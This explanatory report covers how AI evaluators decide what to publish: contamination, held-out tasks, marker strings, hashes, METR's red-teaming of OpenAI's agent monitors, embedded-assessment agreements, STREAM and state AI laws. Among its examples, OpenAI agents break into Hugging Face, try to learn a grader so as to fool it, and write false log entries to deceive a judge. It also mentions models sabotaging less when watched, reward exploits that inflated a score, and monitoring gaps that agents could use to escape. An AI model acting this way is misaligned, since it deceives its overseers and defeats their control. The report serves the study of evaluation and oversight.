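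The missing judge also makes ExploitGym scores hard to compare, because a reader who sees only the test's name can't tell whether a run used the judge. Wang and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if it passed the judge, and by that measure Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Impossible tasks also lower the scores. Mythos Preview solved 17% of the full set, but if 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, it solved between 25% and 29% of the solvable ones.

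### Five reasons to withhold material

The most common reason for withholding test material is contamination. Anthropic suspected it when Opus 4.6 scored 99.8% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose questions and answers are widely available. Contamination is a good reason to withhold questions and answers, and also records of attempts, which often contain both.

A developer can also train a model towards a test without training on any of its questions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, warns that developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training. Deliberate practice isn't always improper. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes some of its puzzles and keeps others private for testing, and Anthropic acknowledged training Opus 4.6 on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The model then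 scored 94% on the private ones. It can't have memorised those answers, but its score still reflects practice on the public puzzles. Publishing detailed descriptions of the tasks carries a similar risk, because a developer can imitate those too.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. This is more serious for tests of behaviour than for tests of skill, since a model that knows it is being watched might refrain from sabotage it would otherwise commit. Evaluators therefore have a reason to withhold the exact scenarios, the invented documents and any peculiarities of the surrounding software. Secrecy offers limited protection, though, because a model can often guess from style alone, as Mythos 5 did when AISI asked it to tell synthetic transcripts from real ones.

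The case for secrecy is strongest where the material could help people do harm. A good test of biological weapons knowledge may contain correct answers that nobody should publish, and a collection of successful jailbreaks shows people how to misuse the model. ISED recommends withholding both from the public, while describing how the evaluator built and validated the dataset and perhaps adding some harmless invented examples. The danger depends on the item. ExploitGym draws on flaws that were already in public databases, so attackers would learn little from a list of them, but a collection of new working attacks produced by the models could be useful to them.

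Companies may withhold information to protect their trade secrets rather than the test. Such secrets can include training methods, internal software and the amount of computing power behind a result. OpenAI gave this reason several times for the Hugging Face investigation, and even had the investigators remove part of a name that one agent had chosen for itself. Outsiders have little chance of judging whether a secret is worth protecting, because they can't see it.

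| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What the evaluator can usually still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Questions, answers, full records of attempts | Number of tasks, how they were chosen, pass or fail for each one |
| Training towards the test | Close descriptions of tasks, large samples | Broad categories, a few examples |
| Models recognising the test | Exact scenarios and settings | What the test measures, how often models suspected a test |
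| Help to people who mean harm | Dangerous answers, jailbreaks, grading rubrics | How experts checked the material, harmless examples |
| Trade secrets | Training methods, internal tools, some computing budgets | Model version, safeguards, number of attempts |

### What these reasons rarely cover

Evaluators often omit details that none of these reasons would justify withholding. The clearest example is the number of participants or tasks. Anthropic, for instance, did not publish the exact group sizes in its bioweapons planning trial. Readers need these numbers to calculate error bars, and publishing them would reveal nothing about the questions.

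Analysis code is usually harmless to publish, since it turns a table of results into averages and error bars. An evaluator can replace the task names with numbers before releasing the table. Some code contains the test answers, and some results include personal data, but the evaluator can normally remove the sensitive part and publish the rest.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how a grader worked so that they could fool it. This is a fair reason to keep a grader's code and instructions away from models that are about to take the test, but not to hide how accurate the grader is. An evaluator can report that a grader agreed with human experts on, say, 188 of 200 answers, and whether its mistakes tended to favour the model, without publishing its instructions. ISED asks evaluators to disclose the extent to which humans checked automated scores.

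Reuel and colleagues found basic settings missing almost everywhere, which is even harder to defend. A prompt template might occasionally be sensitive, but a randomness setting of 0.7 hardly ever is. The median benchmark's public documentation filled in only 10.7% of the researchers' full reporting template. The rest is probably missing because nobody required it and writing it down takes time. Secrecy can't be the main reason, since many of these benchmarks have public questions.

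### Held-out tasks

The simplest compromise between releasing all of the test tasks and releasing none is to publish some and hold out the rest. Readers can inspect the public tasks, and the evaluator can compare a model's scores on the two parts. If the model does much better on the public part, those tasks may have been in its training data.

Comparing a model's scores on public and held-out tasks works only if enough tasks are held out. Suppose a test has 150 public tasks and 50 held-out ones, and a model solves 80% of the public tasks and 60% of the held-out ones. The gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 35 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the evaluator had held out only 20 of the 200 tasks, the same percentages would give an interval of about −2 to 42 points, and the model might have had no advantage on the public tasks. The evaluator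 also has to divide the tasks at random, because otherwise one part could be easier.

According to ISED, evaluators need to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce contamination substantially, and the right amount is still in dispute. The more they withhold, the less outsiders can inspect, and faults in the private tasks can persist for a long time, as they did in FrontierMath. Private tasks can also leak when they are used, because an evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the questions there and trust the developer not to keep them.

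### Marker strings

A marker string, often called a canary string, is a unique sequence of random characters that the evaluator puts in every file of a public test. Developers can search their training data for the sequence and delete any page that contains it. Outsiders can ask a finished model to complete the sequence, and if it succeeds, it was almost certainly trained on pages that contain it.

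A marker in the test material works only if developers search their training data for it, and nothing requires them to. It also fails when people copy questions into a forum post, a paper or a translation without the marker, so a model that can't complete the marker sequence may still have seen the questions. Nor does a marker stop a model from finding the answers during the test. To guard against that, evaluators need to block websites and have someone read the transcripts, though Anthropic's corrections show that both measures can easily miss a case.

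### Published hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long document from its hash or create another document with the same hash. An evaluator can therefore publish the hash of a secret protocol before running a test. An auditor who later sees the protocol can recompute the hash and confirm that the protocol hasn't changed.

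Publishing a hash of a secret protocol before the evaluation gives some of the benefit that Hong and colleagues got from publicly registering their laboratory trial. If an evaluator lowered the pass mark after seeing the results, the protocol would no longer match the hash. The hash should also cover the tasks, the grader and the counting rule, because a change to any of them can change the score.

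A dishonest evaluator could still publish hashes of ten protocols and later reveal only the one with the best result, so outsiders would have to ask about the other nine. The date of the hash proves only that the document existed by then, so the evaluator might already have run the test. Very short secrets are also unsafe, since anyone could find a hashed threshold of 50% by hashing every whole percentage until one matched. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it prevents this. But a valid hash doesn't show that the test is sound, and the method is of little use if nobody outside sees the document.

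### Graded access

Some people can safely see more than the public can. ISED suggests three levels of detail: one for the public, one for trusted bodies such as governments and independent overseers, and one for the developer, who needs to know about weaknesses to fix them. A vetted biologist could then check whether a weapons rubric made sense and publish a verdict without publishing the rubric.

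The public then has to trust the biologist as well as the evaluator. Whoever controls access can also choose sympathetic reviewers or turn down critics, so the rules for granting access matter as much as the security.

Restricting access to test material can fail too. OpenAI's agents applied for access to restricted datasets before they broke into Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues report that a few of them got it. Whoever approved those requests presumably thought they came from people. A model can write a plausible application, so a form that requires a name and a reason is a weak barrier. Anyone who holds dangerous test material would need to confirm who is applying.

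### Records of which model was tested

Even a complete release of test material doesn't show whether the tested model is the one released to the public. This is easy to check for a downloadable model, because the evaluator can publish a hash of the weights for anyone to compare with their own copy. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer could sign a dated record with the hash of the weights, the settings and the safeguards, and later sign another for the public service for comparison. Some processors can also produce a signed statement of the software they have loaded, which gives outsiders evidence beyond the company's word.

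GPT-5's system card doesn't specify which dated version of the model produced its safety scores. A matching record would have shown which version it was, but not how the model behaves or whether the developer tested several versions and reported the best. Even a slight change to the weights also breaks the match, and outsiders can't tell from a hash whether the change matters.

Outsiders may know exactly which model was tested and still have no access to it. An unreleased OpenAI research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted it, so Wijk and colleagues could read its records but couldn't ask it new questions.

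The records may also be unreliable. Some of the agents tried to deceive the judge they expected to read their logs by making a log show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in at least 96 of their roughly 1,300 records, or about 7%. All of them looked like small experiments, but the investigators can't rule out having missed subtler ones. A digital signature added afterwards would only guarantee that nobody had altered the false entry since it was signed. A trustworthy log has to come from a system that the model under test can't access.

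## How much independent evaluators can see and how much they can publish

An evaluator can be independent of a developer and still need the developer's permission to publish. This is usually true of evaluators who work inside the company and see code and records under an agreement that limits what they may say. Evaluators who test the public model as customers rarely need approval to publish, but they see only the model's responses.

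### Three weeks inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents for misaligned behaviour (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They wanted to estimate how much of the agents' work the system covered, and whether an agent could disable or subvert it. They had access to OpenAI's internal code and documentation and to the monitors' prompts and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

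According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers who visited OpenAI had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

METR wrote a 61-page report on OpenAI's internal monitoring system for the company's researchers and security staff, while the public got a broad summary. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that the system could monitor between 75% and 94% of the traffic from agents running GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. METR also found several vulnerabilities that agents could in principle have used to escape monitoring.

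That range is wide, since the system could be missing as little as 6% of the traffic or as much as a quarter. Outsiders would need the underlying data, which belong to OpenAI, to narrow it.

Keeping most of the 61 pages private is reasonable, because a detailed account of the gaps in a monitoring system could help an agent get past it. But OpenAI could also redact sensitive information from the public summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. The limit on disclosing redactions is harder to defend, because stating that "OpenAI removed one important finding" would not help any agent.

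OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. They had also assessed the system only as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it, so the public has no independent evidence about the system OpenAI uses now.

According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC story, the evaluators said the pilot was never meant to give the public full transparency. They expect future evaluations to be more open.

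### Redactions that readers can't see

METR had negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The report opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack got a similar right. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their post except the general scope and terms of the work. But the investigators state at the top of the post whether they believe something important is missing (METR, 2026).

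| METR's work in 2026 | What METR or its partners could see | What the public can learn about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report on four companies | Internal models and their raw reasoning | Nothing important removed, except where noted |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | The final model, a version without safeguards, and raw reasoning | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post |
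| Hugging Face investigation | Records of the agents' actions and reasoning | Whether the investigators thought anything important was missing |
| OpenAI monitoring pilot | Internal code, monitor settings, documents and staff | OpenAI had the right to redact, but the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed |

Suppose a summary describes five weaknesses. If the evaluators can add that nothing important is missing, readers can assume that these were the main ones. But if they can't comment on redactions, readers can't tell whether a sixth, worse weakness was left out.

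A company can also influence a report without deleting anything. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a standard confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had to approve its post. An evaluator in that position might soften a sentence to avoid an argument or to be invited back. There is no public evidence that METR did this, and it deserves credit for telling readers about the arrangement.

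Evaluators can also publish details later. METR (2026) ran a similar exercise on Anthropic's monitoring of its agents and gave the company a 26-page report in March. Only some of METR's own staff saw a redacted version. In May, METR published more detailed findings in its risk report.

### The agreements of November 2026

Outside testers have worked with OpenAI for years, and OpenAI has given some of them early versions of its models since GPT-4. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and a similar pledge from Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman went further and promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

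- Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A second, broader assessment of the monitoring system depends on further agreement about its scope.
- Transluce, a research non-profit, will spend six weeks reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
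- Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

Apollo Research's terms are the most informative. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

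Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the publication rules in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo calls the right to describe its own working conditions "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the deal. The two evaluators lacked this kind of right in the summer.

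The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish something it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week during training, Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the monitoring records. If the records are missing, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers that it declined and how this limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

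This is partly reasonable, since a single employee may be wrong and a confirmed fact is stronger evidence than a casual remark. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over unwritten facts, which are often the ones only an employee could reveal.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise describes what its staff will assess, what they expect to publish and the conditions they will work under. According to Mowshowitz, Transluce can't share results with the public about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It therefore can't warn the public about a model like the one OpenAI's agents used to attack Hugging Face, which was also internal-only. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

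### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

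OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

Both sides are partly right, because the access evaluators need depends on what they are investigating. To find misaligned behaviour in a training run, METR mainly needs the model's saved versions, records of what the model did and the monitors' alerts, all of which OpenAI has agreed to provide. Access to Slack would add little to that work, but it would matter much more to someone checking whether staff had ignored a warning or skipped a required test. Mowshowitz notes, however, that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows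 its own safety practices and commitments.

METR had also proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying in October that outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

OpenAI has reasons for caution. The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. OpenAI's rules for assessors include a section on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But these concerns don't explain why it promised employee-like access.

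Some of the strongest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week there. Both had seen how the company dealt with evaluators, though as former employees they may have a grievance. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's ostensible reason for firing the three was inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. Fair or not, the firings give the remaining staff a reason to say less to the new assessors.

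Mother Jones argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what it covers. In many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams. (The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The objection applies most strongly to Goodfire. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

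The objection is weaker for Apollo, because it chose questions that could embarrass OpenAI and can tell readers when OpenAI withholds something. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the agreements as support for its commitments under a voluntary White House accord. The agreements don't fulfil Altman's broader promise.

### Testing before release and from outside

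Government evaluators fall between the two arrangements. AISI is a public body and often gets models before release, but it still depends on the developer for the version it tests. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it could not verify the final safeguards. A customer who heard only that AISI had tested GPT-5.5 might assume that it had verified the safeguards on the released product.

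Evaluators who use public access avoid this problem because they test what customers get. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, published a leaderboard of models in July 2026. Gray Swan, an AI security company, followed in December with its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks.

Testing publicly available models has advantages over testing under a private agreement with one company. The evaluator can give the same tasks to models from rival companies, which no single company's agreement allows, and can repeat the test whenever a developer changes its product. Other people can also test the same models and dispute the results, most easily if the evaluator releases its tasks, code and item-level results.

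A tracker with 17 benchmarks, like a trial with many outcomes, can show a difference by chance. If two models are equally safe and the benchmarks are independent, there is about a 58% chance that at least one benchmark shows a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. A company can then advertise the benchmark on which its model did better.

The more basic limit is that customers can access only the released product. No outsider could have estimated how much of OpenAI's internal agent traffic its monitors covered. Testers with only this access can't examine unreleased models, training data or versions saved during training, and often can't see a model's raw reasoning. They also can't always tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter, so a good score doesn't show how dangerous the model would be if someone bypassed the filter.

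Money can affect an evaluator's independence even when the developer has no say over publication. A company that sells security services has a commercial interest in showing that AI models are insecure, and in staying on good terms with any developers that buy from it. Non-profits have an interest in satisfying their donors, and government institutes in satisfying ministers. None of these interests proves that a result is wrong, but readers should know about them.

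### What evaluators leave out about themselves

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined existing evaluation reports and found that most left out important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. They propose that each report come with a card stating who the evaluators are, what they set out to test, how they tested it, what they had access to, what protected the process from interference, and how others could review the result.

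By this standard, the public account of OpenAI's monitoring pilot is better than one might expect given the pilot's secrecy. Readers know who did the work and for how long, which version of the system the evaluators tested, and what the evaluators could see. They also know that OpenAI could redact the summary, but they cannot see most of the evidence or find out what OpenAI removed.

Evaluators might publish every score on a leaderboard without disclosing who paid for it or whether any of the ranked companies are their customers. They could disclose this in a few sentences, and concerns about dangerous material or trade secrets don't justify leaving out their funding sources.

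### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

Publishing a finding has limited use if the developer ignores it. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looked for public evidence of how companies and governments responded to 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about the most advanced models. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

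Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those, or 86%, the study found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. It documented that governments or other policymakers made some use of 40 of the 211 findings, about 19%, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% includes every serious finding to which the company did not publicly attribute a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. A company that fixed a fault without disclosing it would therefore count as not having responded, and so might one that gave only a general assurance, as OpenAI did about the vulnerabilities in its monitoring system. The true rate of inaction is probably lower, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

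The study also covers only published evaluations. Companies might respond better to a confidential report, because it can be more specific and comes from evaluators they invited, or worse, because nobody outside would notice if they did nothing.

### The case for confidential audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency alone can't establish whether developers' safety and security claims are true, because many of the relevant details are confidential for good reasons and most readers couldn't interpret them anyway. They propose that outside auditors get deep, secure access to non-public information, check developers' claims against it, and assess their practices against relevant standards.

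The auditing framework defines four levels of assurance, which range from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The monitoring pilot was much closer to the first level. It lasted three weeks and covered one system as it stood on a particular date, and OpenAI supplied the devices.

The pilot is also good evidence for their argument. Readers could not have discovered the vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system from a system card, however long. Finding them took people who could read the code and question the engineers. Publishing the code would have exposed the weaknesses to attackers and to the agents.

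A confidential audit requires readers to trust the auditor instead of the company. They can't recompute the results, as they could with the data, so they have to believe that the auditor was competent, had enough access and would have objected if the company had behaved badly. Access is especially hard to judge from outside, since the auditor may not know what the company left out.

If companies choose and pay their auditors, an auditor known for harsh reports may lose work to a more lenient one. Even an evaluator that takes no fee, such as METR, depends on the company for future access. Independent funding would make auditors less dependent on companies for money, but they would still need the company's permission for access unless a law gave them a right to it.

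Auditors can reduce how much readers have to take on trust without revealing secrets. They can publish the scope of the audit, the access they requested and didn't get, and whether the company removed anything important from the report. A second auditor, chosen by someone else, could review the evidence. If the company agreed, the first auditor could also publish a hash of the full report, so that a regulator who later obtained the report could check that it was unaltered.

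The Belfer Center study reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, drugs, transport and finance. It recommends formal rules for access, for the company's response and repairs, and for verification and follow-up. In the monitoring pilot, the evaluators had access and the company responded. If the evaluators had also had a right to return and test the patches, they could have told the public in one sentence whether the repairs worked, without describing any vulnerabilities.

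## What reporting standards and laws require to be published

The evaluators in OpenAI's monitoring pilot had to negotiate what they could tell the public. A reporting standard specifies some of what should be disclosed in advance, and a law can make disclosure compulsory. STREAM, a voluntary standard from August 2025, calls for far more detail from developers than the American state laws that followed it do.

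### How STREAM works

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what a developer should report in its system card about a chemical or biological benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks). The three lead authors drafted separate checklists, merged them, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two recent cards, and the authors clarified the wording based on their feedback.

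The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance (3):** what danger the test concerns, which scores would be worrying, and a sample question with an answer.
- **Construction and grading (9):** the number of questions, who wrote the answer key, and who or what graded the answers.
- **Elicitation (3):** the model version, the safeguards in place, and the methods used to get its best performance.
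- **Performance (3):** the scores, the error bars with the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline (5):** how human experts did, or why there is no human comparison.
- **Interpretation (5):** the conclusion and what would have changed it, but also how long staff had to consider the results before release and whether they disagreed.

Some criteria apply only to human graders and others only to AI graders, so no test has to meet all 28. Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth one. For error bars, the minimum is a measure such as a confidence interval, and full credit also requires the number of runs. The information has to be in the card itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

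A developer can black out parts of the sample question. It can also leave out other sensitive details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body such as AISI and the card includes a statement from that body.

STREAM doesn't call for code, the full set of questions or item-level results. It includes a question on whether the developer registered its interpretation in advance, but a developer that answers "no" can still get full credit. It grades only the reporting, not the test itself.

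Version 1 of STREAM doesn't cover uplift trials, which is a large omission, although an appendix offers some preliminary advice on them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. According to the article, only the benchmarks had clearly interpretable results, because companies gave too little information about their other tests. STREAM therefore started with the kind of test that companies already reported best.

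### Applying it to a recent card

Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5, in the June 2026 card, is a useful trial of the criteria. It measures misalignment rather than biological knowledge, so STREAM doesn't formally apply, but McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending the standard to other subjects would be fairly easy. These are the criteria that carry over most directly:

| STREAM asks for | The card gives | Still missing |
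|---|---|---|
| Scores that would show the danger is present or absent | A warning that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models | A threshold |
| A sample task and answer | Very few transcripts | The scenarios |
| Number of tasks | About 1,450 | Nothing |
| Scoring method | A scale of 1 to 10 on several dozen dimensions | Nothing obvious |
| The AI grader and its instructions | The judge's name and a sentence on each dimension | The full instructions |
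| Whether anyone compared the grader with people | Nothing | A yes or no |
| Model version | The final version of Mythos 5 | Nothing obvious |
| Elicitation | The investigators' names and abilities | Enough detail to repeat the test |
| Error bars and number of runs | 95% confidence intervals, two investigations per scenario | Nothing |
| A comparison point | Scores for earlier Claude models | A reference point outside the Claude family |

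Anthropic could have fixed one of these gaps with one sentence. The minimum on checking the grader only requires a developer to state whether it compared the grader's judgments with people's, and a developer that didn't can meet it by saying so.

A bigger problem is what each model is compared with. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if developers compare each model only with other models, a gradual rise in the absolute level of danger can go unnoticed. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described Mythos 5's misalignment as "similar to" that of Opus 4.8. A company could truthfully make the same kind of claim about every new model, even if each were slightly worse than the last.

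### How three older cards scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to score three cards from spring 2025, before the standard existed. For each card's best-reported test, they counted the criteria that it met at least partly:

| Card | Criteria met at least partly, best test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
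| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Together, the companies' cards partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, so each company could improve a lot by copying its rivals. No card met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, fully describing elicitation, and stating concretely which results would have refuted the company's conclusion.

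A missing detail can matter a great deal. For example, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that required picking one correct answer, so a reader of the card would have concluded that o3 knew no more virology than o1. SecureBio, the non-profit that designed the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, which requires finding every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement the easier format didn't show. OpenAI wasn't concealing this, since it had named the format it used and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation.

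Google's card had a different gap. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. (On the virology test, the experts had taken the harder version.)

All three scorers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some criteria differently. They invited the companies to dispute the grades. The cards they chose were among the most detailed of their time, so the scores probably overstate how well the industry as a whole reported then. Reporting seems to them to have become more detailed over time.

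### Guidance from Canada and OpenAI

Canada's guidance for evaluators is shorter than STREAM and covers every kind of test. ISED asks evaluators to explain, at a minimum, what the test is for, how it works, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the results are, and any conflicts of interest. It also says expectations should be proportionate to the risk.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) asks outside evaluators to report what their test is meant to show, what the tasks involve, which system they tested, how much computing power they allowed, how they elicited the system's abilities, and how they looked for misleading results. All of this is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". The list is for outside evaluators, so it doesn't commit OpenAI to the same detail in its own cards.

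All three documents ask for a description of the method, and none requires evaluators to publish the full protocol, raw results or analysis code. They differ on the details:

- On code, ISED goes furthest. It wants evaluators to make clear the formula or code behind a score, the AI judge's version and prompt, and any instructions to human graders. STREAM asks for an example of the grader's prompt, and OpenAI's list mentions neither code nor the grader's prompt.
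- On test questions, STREAM wants one example and OpenAI wants enough detail to show what skills the tasks require. ISED wants a thorough description but advises against publishing a whole dataset.
- On statistics, STREAM and ISED ask for error bars, which OpenAI's list omits.
- On conflicts of interest, ISED asks for a general disclosure, while STREAM asks mainly about the affiliations of graders and question writers. OpenAI doesn't mention them.

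OpenAI's list is better than STREAM on one important point, because it covers whether a model got its score by exploiting flaws in the task or its scoring. The playbook cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which initially put the model's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR's reviewers excluded successes that relied on such exploits. STREAM has no criterion for this, so a developer could have published the 13-hour figure and still received full marks.

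OpenAI also asks evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its own coding tool. This makes sense if customers use Codex, but the company under test is then recommending part of the test setup.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its disclosure rules, in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.law), require a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must summarize the company's risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card counts as a transparency report if it contains this information. Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

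The section doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. It "encourages" companies to follow the industry's best practices but doesn't require them to, so a company can ignore STREAM and still comply.

A company may redact its documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These requirements are better than the terms of OpenAI's monitoring pilot, but they may have little effect on how test results are reported. A company that leaves the number of participants out of a summary hasn't redacted anything, so it apparently doesn't have to explain the omission.

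Large developers must also summarize any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally and send the summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same rules on transparency reports, system cards and redactions (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). Under the act, a large developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new state office make rules. That office could become important if it has the power to define what counts as an adequate summary.

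The RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A company therefore doesn't have to report how its model responds to a suicidal teenager, or whether the model can change people's votes.

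Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including violations of the company's own framework. But a company that promised a trial like Hong and colleagues' and skipped it would risk a first fine of at most about half the trial's cost.

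### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the legislature passed in May 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the law as requiring similar frameworks and transparency reports, along with annual independent audits. New York's bill originally required audits too, but legislators dropped that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

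The audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that auditors must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. They report whether the company has substantially complied with the law and explain any failures. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law sets detailed conflict-of-interest requirements for auditors.

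These are audits of compliance. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every test in its framework, but might not rerun the tests or judge their quality. Still, the auditor would see records that the public can't, and could notice if the company had skipped a test or described one wrongly.

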